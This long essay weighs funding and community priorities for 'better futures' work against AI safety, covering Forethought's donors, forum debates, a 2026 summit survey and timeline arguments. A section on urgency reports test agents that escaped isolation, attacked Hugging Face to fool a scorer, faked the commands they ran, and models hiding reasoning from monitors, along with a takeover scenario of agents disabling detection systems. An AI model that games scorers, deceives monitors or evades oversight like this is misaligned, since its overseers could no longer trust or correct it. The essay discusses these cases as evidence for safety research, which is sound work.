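Forethought began with money from two wealthy donors, whom it did not name. Around December 2025, it reported raising $5.2 million from private donors and institutions over the previous 12 months, more than its baseline budget for 2026.

Forethought's support from the largest funders is less direct. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, have both evaluated Forethought and recommend it to people in their networks. In *Forethought has room for more funding*, its head wrote that the organisation doesn't fit the current preferences of Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, but gave no reasons. Forethought therefore relies on private donors who share its outlook, and they can't easily fill the gap alone.

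Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who also distributes grants on Manifund, gave Forethought money because large donors seemed unlikely to meet the whole need. He admitted that he hadn't read much of its work and was relying partly on the opinions of people he respected. If Coefficient Giving, Longview and individual donors all consult the same people, a few judgements can influence several funders at once, and their endorsements are less independent than they look.

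Coefficient Giving funds some other work in the area. In a reply to MacAskill's essay, a Coefficient Giving staff member said that one of the organization's teams was willing to fund more projects to attract people to his list of causes than it received applications for. Before it closed the Forecasting Fund, Coefficient Giving gave more to forecasting than Forethought's entire budget, though those grants are only partly relevant. Longview has published no total for this kind of work.

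The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Jaan Tallinn, has been the most explicit in naming the quality of the future as a goal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, the fund's recent rounds concentrated on technical safety, policy, and preserving freedom and fairness as AI develops. In 2026 it also tried separate rounds for animal welfare, climate change and human self-enhancement. The announcement doesn't break down the money by subject, so the share going to freedom and fairness is unclear.

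Because nobody publishes a total for better futures work, the best available comparison is between individual budgets and grants.

| Recipient or programme | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $4.1–5.1 million | Planned spending in 2026, including work on AI risk |
| Rethink Priorities' digital minds team | $0.8 million | Expected spending in 2025, including other subjects |
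| Center on Long-Term Risk | $0.4 million | Donations sought to complete its 2026 budget |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $12.9 million | Two gifts in early 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme | Over $100 million | Expected grants in 2026 |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest AI safety organisations and now campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Good Ventures, and $2.9 million from another donor. Moskovitz's gift alone is almost twice Forethought's expansion budget. AI safety as a whole, including the safety teams at AI companies, must spend far more than MIRI receives.

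The funding gap between survival and flourishing is therefore large, even if all of Forethought's spending counts as work on flourishing. The biosecurity programme alone expected to give away about 20 times as much as Forethought planned to spend. This supports MacAskill and Trammell's claim that flourishing is neglected, but a smaller budget doesn't by itself show that extra money would do more good. Forethought had more promising candidates than it could afford to hire, while Coefficient Giving was willing to fund more work than it received applications for. At least part of the shortage is of organisations that can employ people and supervise new projects.

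### Money from AI companies

Much larger sums may be coming. In October 2025, MacAskill expected the rising value of AI companies to leave hundreds of people with very substantial amounts to give, billions of dollars in total. One billion dollars would cover Forethought's expansion budget for almost 200 years. Rethink Priorities was also preparing research for many new major donors in 2026, and Nanda considered possible donations from Anthropic's staff a minor reason to be less cautious with the money he had.

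Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The money won't necessarily go to longtermist causes, and even donors who care about AI might prefer alignment or global health. By late 2026, the expected money had a clearer effect on people's plans than on any published budget. Forethought doesn't name all its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much it already receives from people with shares in AI companies.

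Forethought has started to advise such donors. A July podcast was about whether they should save their money until AI progress becomes explosive. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed spending the money on AI labour at that point, and why wealthy people should consider letting others decide where much of their money goes. If AI can do the research, the supply of trained people would limit spending less. But donors who wait would not help organisations that need to hire now, and by the time they spend, decisions made early in the transition might be hard to change.

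Accepting this money would also create a conflict of interest. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with the companies that build AI and too willing to let AI take charge of the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The first charge is serious for a field that is supposed to advise on limiting those companies' power. Forethought works with AI companies on safeguards against coups, and Joe Carlsmith, one of the researchers who recommend Forethought to donors, now works at Anthropic. These connections help Forethought get safeguards adopted, but they could also make it reluctant to recommend measures that would cost its supporters a lot of money. Someone asked at the launch why Forethought wouldn't name its first two donors, given how common conflicts of interest are in AI. Publishing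 the names of large donors, and any shares they hold in AI companies, would let readers judge for themselves.

The second charge fits Forethought less well. It studies when people should hand decisions to AI, and in September 2026 it released a podcast on whether to hand over the most important ones. But it has no official position, and much of its other work is about keeping small groups from using AI to take power from everyone else.

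## How far longtermists' stated priorities have moved

Budgets show donors' priorities only indirectly, because they also depend on which organisations exist and who has money to give. Since 2025, the organisers of two events have asked people directly whether the quality of the future deserves more effort.

### The debate week of March 2025

During the EA Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week, readers could mark on a scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed that, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures in which we survive. "At the margin" referred to where the next uncommitted donor or talented person would do most good, so voters had to consider tractability as well as importance. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) explained that he chose the topic because people on the forum were using the word "longtermism" less, while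 terms like "post-AGI governance" were starting to appear.

The wrap-up post, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image and gives no total or average in the text. The best record of opinion is therefore the comments people attached to their votes, which Tremlett (2025) collected in *Discussion Thread*.

Tractability was the most common reason for prioritising extinction risk. One voter thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Another thought extinction might be the only thing we can affect whose consequences would predictably last. Voters on the other side gave more varied reasons. Some thought few others were working on how to reach a worthwhile future. Some expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness, so they thought making survival more likely would do harm. Others disagreed mainly because they thought extinction, as the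 organisers defined it, would almost certainly not happen.

Two people with the same priorities could therefore vote differently. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with the statement but wrote that existential risk from AI "deserves most attention". Another reader assumed he had put his picture at the wrong end of the line.

### What counted as extinction

Cotton-Barratt had voted correctly, because a footnote defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI. If an AI killed every human and then built its own civilisation, that would not be extinction under this definition, so preventing the takeover would count as improving the future, not as reducing extinction.

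| Outcome | Are humans extinct? | Is it extinction under the footnote? |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone and no other intelligent species evolves | Yes | Yes |
| A pandemic kills everyone and another species later builds a civilisation | Yes | No |
| AI kills everyone and builds a civilisation | Yes | No |
| AI takes over but keeps some humans alive | No | No |
| A human dictator rules forever | No | No |

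The definition of extinction changes the numbers a lot. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of AI takeover this century and a separate 1% chance of a pandemic that ends intelligent life for good. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would kill nearly all humans about a third of the time. On that assumption, the risk of human extinction is about 7.7%, but the risk of extinction under the footnote's definition is 1%. The total risk of existential catastrophe is 21% if takeovers that leave humans alive also count.

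In Tremlett's symposium, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in the footnote's sense at much less than 1% this century. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90% unless governments enforce a moratorium. They disagreed about both the danger from AI and what counts as extinction. Moorhouse counted any surviving AI as survival, while Colbourn counted a takeover by an AI that wiped out humanity as extinction, because he didn't think such an AI would be alive in the relevant sense or matter morally.

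MacAskill warned during the week that the wording would confuse people, because most AI safety work counted as improving futures. He expected few people to understand the statement properly and still agree with it. At least one voter, William Kiely, deliberately ignored the footnote because it gave the statement a completely different meaning from the ordinary one.

On the second day, Tremlett considered changing the footnote so that a world run by unconscious AI would count as extinction and a world of morally valuable digital minds would not. Cotton-Barratt objected that voters would then have to agree on what is morally valuable before they could agree on what is extinct. He preferred to use four aims that MacAskill had distinguished:

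- Make sure there is a future for intelligent life from Earth at all.
- Make futures under human control better.
- Make futures under AI control better.
- Make human control more likely.

Cotton-Barratt suggested debating the first and last aims against the middle two. This would have grouped preventing AI takeover with survival, where most longtermists expect it to be. MacAskill and Trammell's model also treats a takeover as a matter of survival if it leaves a near-worthless future. Votes on the original statement don't measure support for moving effort from AI safety to better futures work, because someone who wanted every spare dollar to go to alignment could have voted either way.

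### Did the question matter?

Some readers thought the debate would have been of little use even with a better definition. Cotton-Barratt called the question "not-super-action-guiding", since much of the work people do affects both survival and the quality of the future. Dan Keys compared AI takeover to a serious car crash, which may kill you or leave you with a much worse life. Careful driving reduces both risks, so a driver doesn't need to decide which is the stronger reason to be careful.

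The sharpest complaint came from an adviser to wealthy donors outside effective altruism. The adviser said that almost none of these donors choose projects by whether the benefit comes from survival or from a better future, and that few projects fall clearly on one side. The adviser also worried that publicly weighing extinction against other losses would make the movement look out of touch, and would have preferred a week of debate on foreign aid or the risk of war between great powers. The organiser replied that the debate was meant to make people within the movement examine their assumptions, and that Forethought would probably think the distinction affects more projects than the adviser did.

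The adviser is right about most current spending, but the question matters for some newer causes. Siebe Rozendal, another commenter, gave the example of work on digital sentience. This work could greatly affect how good the future is but has little effect on extinction risk, so a funder who cares only about extinction has almost no reason to pay for it.

### The 2026 summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only event for people who lead or influence work on existential risk. In February 2026, before that year's summit, its organisers surveyed the attendees. They published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

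The organisers asked whether the community working on existential risk should put more or less into each of several areas. They scored the answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". AI-enabled human takeover had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Better futures work averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, which has been the central worry of AI safety, averaged −0.14.

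The negative score is small. The 59 responses add up to about eight points below zero, so the average would have been close to zero if eight people had answered one step higher. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, but those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. The organisers set a demanding definition of AGI: AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people can. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2033. Several said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone, so some of those who gave later dates mainly expected robots to take longer.

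In another question, respondents could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between the United States and China ranked highest. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15% of respondents, or about nine people. That is somewhat below the 21% or so that each field would have received if everyone had made three choices and the choices had been spread evenly.

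Respondents were still worried about AI. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. This question had the same problem as the debate week, since respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One didn't count it as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no present-day humans around. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment fairly likely and not necessarily bad.

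### Who answered, and what they had read

A commenter on the published results called the survey an echo chamber. According to the commenter, the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and recommended memos in which some of the group's most prominent members argued for work on human takeover. The organisers then polled the guests and presented the answers as what leaders in the field believe. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

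Another commenter named five groups with different outlooks, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. Someone who had attended thought about half of the five were decently represented. The commenter was more concerned that such a large gathering includes a few people who shape the field's ideas and many who don't, and that an average gives them all equal weight.

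An organiser accepted that the guests shared an outlook, and that some had answered after reading the memos and the programme, which included talks on human takeover. But the organisers recommended particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes instead. Memos on the risks from aligned AI did well in those votes, while some of those first recommended did worse. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before reading much, but didn't have full data.

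The votes are good evidence that the organisers didn't create the enthusiasm for these topics. They don't resolve the complaint about who was invited, because people chosen for similar views will tend to vote for similar memos. Comparing early responses with late ones would show whether the memos changed anyone's mind, but not what the people who weren't invited think. The results are best read as the opinion of one influential network, which is important for funding because its members advise many of the same donors.

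### More of what, and instead of what?

The first critic also thought the question about resources was ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed total, so that more for one area meant less for another. Others may have wanted every area to grow and voted for more of nearly everything. One respondent said that they all deserved much more support and that the answers mainly showed which areas seemed most neglected.

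Someone could therefore give misaligned takeover a low score and still think it the biggest danger. Suppose donors spend $100 million on preventing misaligned takeover and $5 million on preventing human takeover. Moving $10 million from the first to the second would triple the smaller budget and cut the larger by a tenth. Someone who favoured that transfer could answer "less" for misaligned takeover and still want it to receive six times as much money as human takeover.

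In one forum discussion, a participant guessed that effective altruists and AI safety researchers still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of human power. The participant suspected that part of the apparent change in priorities was a correction to that ratio. They also took their own poll at the summit as some evidence of a shift, but only 16 people responded.

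Some people now give more weight to the danger of humans using AI to seize power, and the discussion of *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* includes several reasons for this. If AI improves steadily and fairly fast, a few people may have time to see the advantage of controlling superintelligence and plan for it, while governments are still too slow to react. The US federal government also seems unusually opposed to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers. These reasons support work on coups more than work on questions such as who should own distant galaxies. They may help explain why human takeover scored higher than better futures work at the summit.

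The organisers published answers from a single month, so the survey shows what respondents wanted then but not how far their priorities had moved. "Better futures" is also a loose category. One respondent treated digital sentience as part of it, although the organisers listed the two separately.

### The wider community

The EA Survey, a much larger poll of people involved in effective altruism, has run repeatedly since 2015. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports how about 1,850 people rated a range of causes. AI risk and global health tied for first, with about 70% of respondents calling each a top or near-top priority. AI risk was a top priority for 35% of respondents, and global health for 30%. Biosecurity and animal welfare came next. Only the ratings for AI risk and animal welfare had risen since 2022.

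The two polls aren't comparable, though this result looks like the opposite of the summit's. The causes Pedersen and Moss report on don't include better futures work or human power grabs, so a respondent who feared an AI-enabled coup might well have rated "AI risks" highly. Respondents also divided the movement's resources between broad categories, giving about 35% to longtermist causes, 37% to helping people in the near term and 24% to animals. The longtermist category combined survival and flourishing.

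The closest evidence is how strongly respondents agreed with a set of philosophical statements. Agreement that effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good fell by about 0.1 on a five-point scale between 2022 and 2024. Respondents split into two camps on this, with a neutral average. Agreement that most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds rose by about the same amount, though respondents on average remained mildly sceptical. These changes are tiny, and the people answering may also have changed. The 2022 *EA Survey* had about 3,000 respondents.

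People who called themselves highly engaged in the movement gave 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the rest. The summit's guests, who are even more involved, may well have moved towards better futures work before most members had heard of it. The 2024 survey was too early to show whether others followed, because MacAskill didn't publish *Better Futures* until August 2025.

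Since then, the evidence on the wider community has mostly been about what people chose to discuss. *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, held on the EA Forum in March 2026, was about whether AGI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals. The idea had come third in a readers' vote, according to *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026). In June, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* asked readers whether aligning AI to humans would avoid moral catastrophes for animals and digital minds. One reader expected an aligned AI to see how good and bad apply to animals, while another thought digital minds would fare even worse than animals have. Both events started from a future in which humans keep control and asked what could still go wrong, which is the question behind better futures work. But forum readers choose whether to take part, and their interest in the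 question doesn't show how much money or labour they would move to it.

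## Whether the new work takes effort from urgent AI safety

If longtermists put more people and money into better futures work, some of both would probably come from AI safety, because the same communities support the two fields. Critics fear that this would weaken the effort to control AI just when it matters most. Their argument has three premises:

1. Nobody knows how to keep very capable AI under control, and there may be little time left to find out.
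2. People and money that go to work on flourishing would otherwise go to AI safety.
3. Questions about what makes a good future can wait until safe AI can help people answer them.

The conclusion is that longtermists should concentrate on safety for now.

Different people make different parts of this argument, and they don't agree on everything. On urgency, Dickens (2026) writes in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* that if alignment succeeds, it won't be because civilisation "treated the problem with the gravity it deserves". On competition for effort, Dai worries in *Wei Dai's Shortform* about "creating (or redirecting) a movement" to work on AI risks other than takeover. Someone who replied to Dai thought that many of those risks would be either too hard to solve in time or "rendered moot" by a well-aligned superintelligence. Dai thinks the danger is great and time is short,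 but he strongly disagrees that philosophical questions can wait for AI's help.

### How urgent is AI safety?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Each agent had to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated on an unapproved message board and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, sent two staff to OpenAI along with an investigator from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and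 files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, recounts that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the automated scorer. She had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, but they had already found a trick that produced the answer to any task in the test, and they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments for the group. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another.

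Cotra thinks the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to run secretly inside an AI company for a long time. They could then disable the systems meant to detect them, recruit newer models, and gain control of the company as it handed them more of its work.

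Cotra's 50% is only a judgement, because there is no agreed way to measure how close the world is to a takeover. The agents were trying to get a good score, and she says they made little effort to hide from people. A commenter asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines without internet access. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better isolation, which might well have prevented it. But isolation won't help much once companies use such agents for their own work, because the agents need access to the companies' systems.

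In November, Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on the news site Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources. She reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Her sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Outsiders can't examine the tests, but Anthropic's alignment lead had already written publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

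Dickens had argued in March that the world wasn't making a serious attempt to solve alignment. He contrasted the Apollo programme, whose engineers planned for remote possibilities, with the response to COVID. He said that investment in AI capabilities was over 100 times investment in safety, that companies dropped safety commitments that became hard to keep, and that every leading company with an alignment plan intended to have AI solve the problem. He didn't see how the risk of extinction on the current path could be below 25%, though he said it might be lower if superintelligence were 30 years away. He put the risk at 80% if people build superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

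Dickens admitted that he had spent little time justifying his claims. Carelessness is also most alarming if alignment is hard, and researchers still disagree about how hard it is. Even so, the later events support his claim that companies were building systems they couldn't reliably contain.

Urgency affects what people need to do first, since a loss of control within a few years could end the chance to do anything else. But urgency alone doesn't make safety the larger problem. In MacAskill and Trammell's model, survival is the larger problem only if S is below F.

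The danger also makes some work on flourishing more urgent. Mills reports a debate about whether companies should keep their best models for internal use. This might stop criminals from using them, but it would also give a few executives exclusive access to the most capable AI. Davidson and his co-authors think such access is one of the main ways a coup could happen.

### Do the two fields compete?

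The new work is more likely to compete with AI safety for people than for money. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) expects that if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, efforts to make AI go well will be short of talent rather than funding, because new projects couldn't train people fast enough to make good use of tens of billions of dollars. Memos written for the 2026 Summit on Existential Security also broadly agreed that AI safety lacked people more than money. If safety organisations can't make good use of another $1 million this year, a donor who gives it to research on digital minds takes little away from them.

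However, the donor could save the money to pay for AI labour later, an option Forethought also discusses. A dollar spent on flourishing today might therefore otherwise have bought safety research in 2030. The size of the loss depends on whether AI becomes good at safety research well before it becomes too dangerous to rely on.

Whether the new work takes people from AI safety depends largely on their skills. A lawyer who studies property rights in space probably wouldn't have become a machine-learning engineer otherwise, but could have worked on AI regulation. AI safety also needs people who can draft laws, negotiate and campaign. Dickens mostly complains about how companies behave, which technical researchers can't fix alone, and the summit's guests ranked advocacy and policy well above technical research.

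Philosophers might be useful to AI safety too. Dai compared alignment teams without professional philosophers to a team building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. He knew of only one philosopher, Amanda Askell, who worked directly with alignment researchers, and complained that others in the area, including MacAskill, worked on alignment far less than full time.

University groups also compete for the same students. AI safety groups have often displaced effective altruism groups on campuses, and MacAskill wanted more students to learn about subjects such as AI rights and the concentration of power. The best counterargument he had heard was that AI safety is growing so fast that students who join a broader group instead will miss an unusually good chance to enter the field. He found this argument strong and suggested running both kinds of group with shared events where possible.

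So far, work on flourishing can't have taken much effort from AI safety. If AI safety employed 1,000 people and all of Forethought's roughly 13 planned staff joined them, its workforce would grow by 1.3%. The real loss may be larger, because Forethought tries to hire experienced researchers who could do valuable work almost anywhere. Meeting MacAskill's targets for how many effective altruists should work on newer causes would move far more people, so the objection is much stronger against his plans for the movement than against current work on flourishing.

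### Can questions about a good future wait?

If work on flourishing does take effort from safety, that is a mistake only if the effort would have done more good in safety. Critics think it would, because safe superintelligence could quickly answer questions that would take human researchers decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some decisions, such as whose orders a company's AI will follow, have to be made before superintelligence is available to help.

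Whether raising F does more good than raising S can depend on timing. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. A safety team could raise S by 0.1 percentage points, which would add 0.0001 to the expected value of the future. A second team could raise F by 0.1 points, which would add 0.0008 if people make some important decision before AI can help with it, and nothing otherwise. The two teams do equal good if there is a one in eight chance that the decision comes first. But if raising F takes ten times as much effort, the safety team does more good for the same effort even if the decision is certain to come first.

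Another reason to concentrate on alignment, according to the person who replied to Dai, is that some of the other problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. If it takes 50 years to understand consciousness, a three-year head start won't be enough to learn which digital minds can suffer. It might still help people avoid committing to an answer, for example by writing laws that expire.

Dai doubts that AI's help will be good enough even if it arrives in time. He describes a philosophical problem as an exponentially growing tree of arguments, replies, and replies to those replies. Nobody knows how much of the tree people must explore before they can trust a conclusion, and philosophers who have read the same arguments still disagree. AI could add branches much faster than people can read them. People would then be tempted to let AI draw the conclusions too, especially if new technology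 made the questions urgent. He considers it "enormously risky" to go through the AI transition in this position, even with AI systems that accept human correction.

If Dai is right, waiting is dangerous even for decisions that people could postpone until after superintelligence arrives. But his argument doesn't show that philosophers can make enough progress in the next few years. It supports slowing AI down at least as much as it supports moving people from safety to philosophy.

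### When does each kind of work do the most good?

In January 2026, Forethought published a research note, which it described as rough, questioning whether longtermists should plan for AGI arriving very soon. People sometimes argue that they should, because few others are prepared for it and the risk of AI takeover would be highest. The note compares how much good the same effort would do, which it calls leverage, depending on when AI research becomes fully automated. It leaves aside how likely each date is.

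The value of preventing a takeover depends partly on what kind of future would follow. Forethought estimates that this future would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, and 55–90% more valuable than if it came by 2045. The table shows these estimates on a scale where the 2035 case is 100.

| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
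| Likely leader | A current US company | Probably the US, possibly China | The US or China, about equally likely |
| Value of the future without AI takeover | 67–77 | 100 | 53–65 |
| Main reason the value is lower | A few people are more likely to gain extreme power | – | Authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence |

A researcher who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do more good in the 2027 case only if they could reduce it there by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage this. Donors probably can't, because they need time to build organisations that can use their money. Forethought concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage if automation is two to ten years away, and that direct work is best suited to the near end of that range and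 funding to the far end.

Work on flourishing probably has the most leverage if automation is at least ten years away. Takeover is then less likely, so there is more likely to be a future to improve. A longer wait also gives new fields time to grow. The effective altruism community has grown by roughly 10–25% a year, and at those rates it would be about 2.4 to 7.5 times as large after nine years.

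The estimates depend on debatable judgements, especially about how much Chinese influence would reduce the future's value. The note also compares each kind of work only with itself at different dates, so it doesn't show which kind is better if automation comes in, say, 2030. It does imply that the sooner researchers expect automation, the more reason they have to choose safety over flourishing. Anyone who concluded from the events of 2026 that AGI was closer than they had thought should therefore have moved somewhat towards safety, even if they accepted Forethought's whole argument.

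People choosing between plans also have to consider how likely each date is. *Timelines to what?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests treating important decisions about AI as spread over many possible dates, and considering how much influence people would have at each. Suppose one project would help only if AGI came in 2028, and another would help only if it came in 2045 but would then do three times as much good. Someone who thinks 2028 is four times as likely as 2045 should still choose the first project.

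A commenter on *Broad Timelines* expected work meant for early AGI to transfer fairly well to later dates, and thought that work meant for later dates was usually less useful if AGI came early. They also doubted that a high fraction of work should go to better futures, though they were very uncertain. By contrast, a commenter on *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* wanted people to spread their bets and put a substantial share on alignment turning out to be easy. In that case, extra safety research would add little, and choices about power and rights would matter more.

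### Pausing AI now or later

If time is the main constraint on both safety and flourishing, slowing AI down might help both. On 20 April 2026, in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited forum readers to ask Moorhouse questions. One reader was surprised that MacAskill would rather pause AI development once it reaches about human level than pause immediately. MacAskill expects a surviving civilisation to achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. The reader argued that the early part of the AI transition offers many chances to improve on this, but that few people are working on them yet, so most will be missed without a pause.

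The reader suggested that researchers could use an early pause to study how to make AI better at philosophy, look for safe ways to build the morally uncertain AI that MacAskill favours, and persuade companies to consider it. More people would also have time to learn about better futures work before development resumed.

Davidson replied that a pause would do much more for these problems, plausibly ten times as much, if AI were already capable enough to help solve them. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now. He still thought that a world about to agree on a pause would be better than the actual one, and he supported efforts to make a pause possible. He also partly agreed with Holly Elmore, who campaigns for an immediate pause, that arguing about the exact date could make any pause less likely.

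The reader asked why there could be only one pause, since an early one could set a precedent and create the institutions needed for the next. It could also give researchers time to improve AI's philosophical ability, which might otherwise fall further behind its abilities in science and in manipulating people. Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads PauseAI Germany, likewise argues that each new model makes a pause harder, and that concentrated power and gradual disempowerment could make it harder still.

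Davidson agreed that an early pause might make a later one more likely, but it might also make one less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it. He thought a pause soon after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing. For the same total delay, he was inclined to prefer slowing down to pausing, so that researchers could deal with problems as they arose. He was also more hopeful about philosophy because, unlike science, it can progress through thinking alone, without waiting for experiments.

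Suppose Davidson is right that a later pause would be worth ten times as much as an early one. An early pause would then double in value if it raised the chance of a later one by ten percentage points, and would do more harm than good if it lowered that chance by more than ten points. Neither side had evidence about this effect, which could matter more than anything researchers achieved during the early pause.

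The exchange weakens the charge that concern for flourishing distracts from safety. The reader used MacAskill's pessimism about the quality of the future to argue for a pause, which many people concerned about AI takeover already want. Even someone who expects alignment to succeed could support a pause for the sake of flourishing.

### Work that serves both aims

Much of the work that better futures researchers do is also useful for safety. In October 2026, Forethought published research on weak points in military AI command and on difficult cases in how AI should behave. It also argued that the United States could probably slow AI research without losing its advantage over China, because that advantage comes mainly from having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not from a lead of a few months.

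MacAskill has also worked on AI takeover directly. In an interview with Wiblin, he suggested training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that a misaligned one would rather accept a modest payment than gamble on a rebellion. Suppose a rebellion has a 10% chance of gaining an AI 1,000 units of resources, and people offer it 50 units to cooperate. An AI that maximises expected resources would rebel, since 10% of 1,000 is 100. If it instead values resources by their square root, the offer is worth about 7.1 to it and the rebellion about 3.2, so it would accept. This works only if training produces risk aversion and the AI trusts people to pay.

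If a project is among the best available for safety, any benefit to flourishing takes nothing away from safety. But a project that serves both aims may do less for safety than the best project designed only for safety, in which case choosing it means giving up some progress on safety, even if the project is worthwhile overall.

The charge is strongest against work that does little for safety, such as research on who should own distant galaxies. Few people propose expanding that work much. Moorhouse, who is part of Forethought's space research programme, said in April that he didn't think space governance should be the next big cause in effective altruism.

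### Does talk of utopia cost safety its allies?

Better futures work could also harm AI safety by reducing support for it. Laws to control AI need the backing of voters and politicians who have never heard of longtermism. Some of them may stop listening if the same experts also discuss filling galaxies with digital minds or handing the world to a worthy AI successor. A reader told Moorhouse that longtermism had already hurt effective altruism, because critics could point out that some of the movement's founders cared about people millions of years from now.

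Moorhouse found this plausible, but said that whether an idea is good publicity doesn't determine whether it is true. He added that most of Forethought's work doesn't require strong longtermism, because the problems involved could matter enormously within our lifetimes. His reply doesn't cover the ownership of other star systems.

Some of the new subjects may win allies for AI safety. One respondent to the summit survey thought politicians and the public might find the danger of people using AI to seize power easier to understand than other risks. A voter who finds it hard to believe that an AI would rebel can still imagine a president with an army of obedient robots. The risk to AI safety's reputation therefore comes mainly from the most speculative subjects, and researchers can reduce it by keeping those subjects separate from campaigns for AI laws.

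### When the charge succeeds

The dispute is mostly about whether questions about a good future can wait. MacAskill and Davidson already accept that AI is dangerous, and some people clearly could work in either field. If waiting does no harm, even a small loss to safety is a mistake, but some loss may be worth accepting if early choices are likely to last.

| What someone believes | Does the charge succeed? |
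|---|---|
| Takeover is likely, AGI is two or three years away, and safe AI would correct any early mistakes | Yes, against almost all work that doesn't also help safety |
| Takeover is likely and AGI is two or three years away, but early mistakes would last | Partly: work on coups and AI character is still worthwhile, but most work on more distant questions isn't |
| Takeover is fairly unlikely, AGI is at least ten years away, and early mistakes would last | No, unless flourishing proves far less tractable than safety |
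| Nearly every surviving civilisation reaches a near-best future | Yes, whenever AGI arrives |

The Hugging Face attack and the reports from inside AI companies are good reasons to expect danger sooner, but they provide very little evidence about whether early mistakes would last. Two people could therefore agree about the risk of takeover and still disagree about the charge that the new work takes effort from urgent AI safety.

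The choice also depends on a person's skills. An experienced alignment researcher who expects AGI by 2029 has a strong reason to stay in safety, even if early mistakes would last, because Forethought's own analysis suggests that this is when such a person can do the most to prevent a takeover. A constitutional lawyer with the same beliefs might do more good by working out how to stop a company or a president from using AI to seize power.
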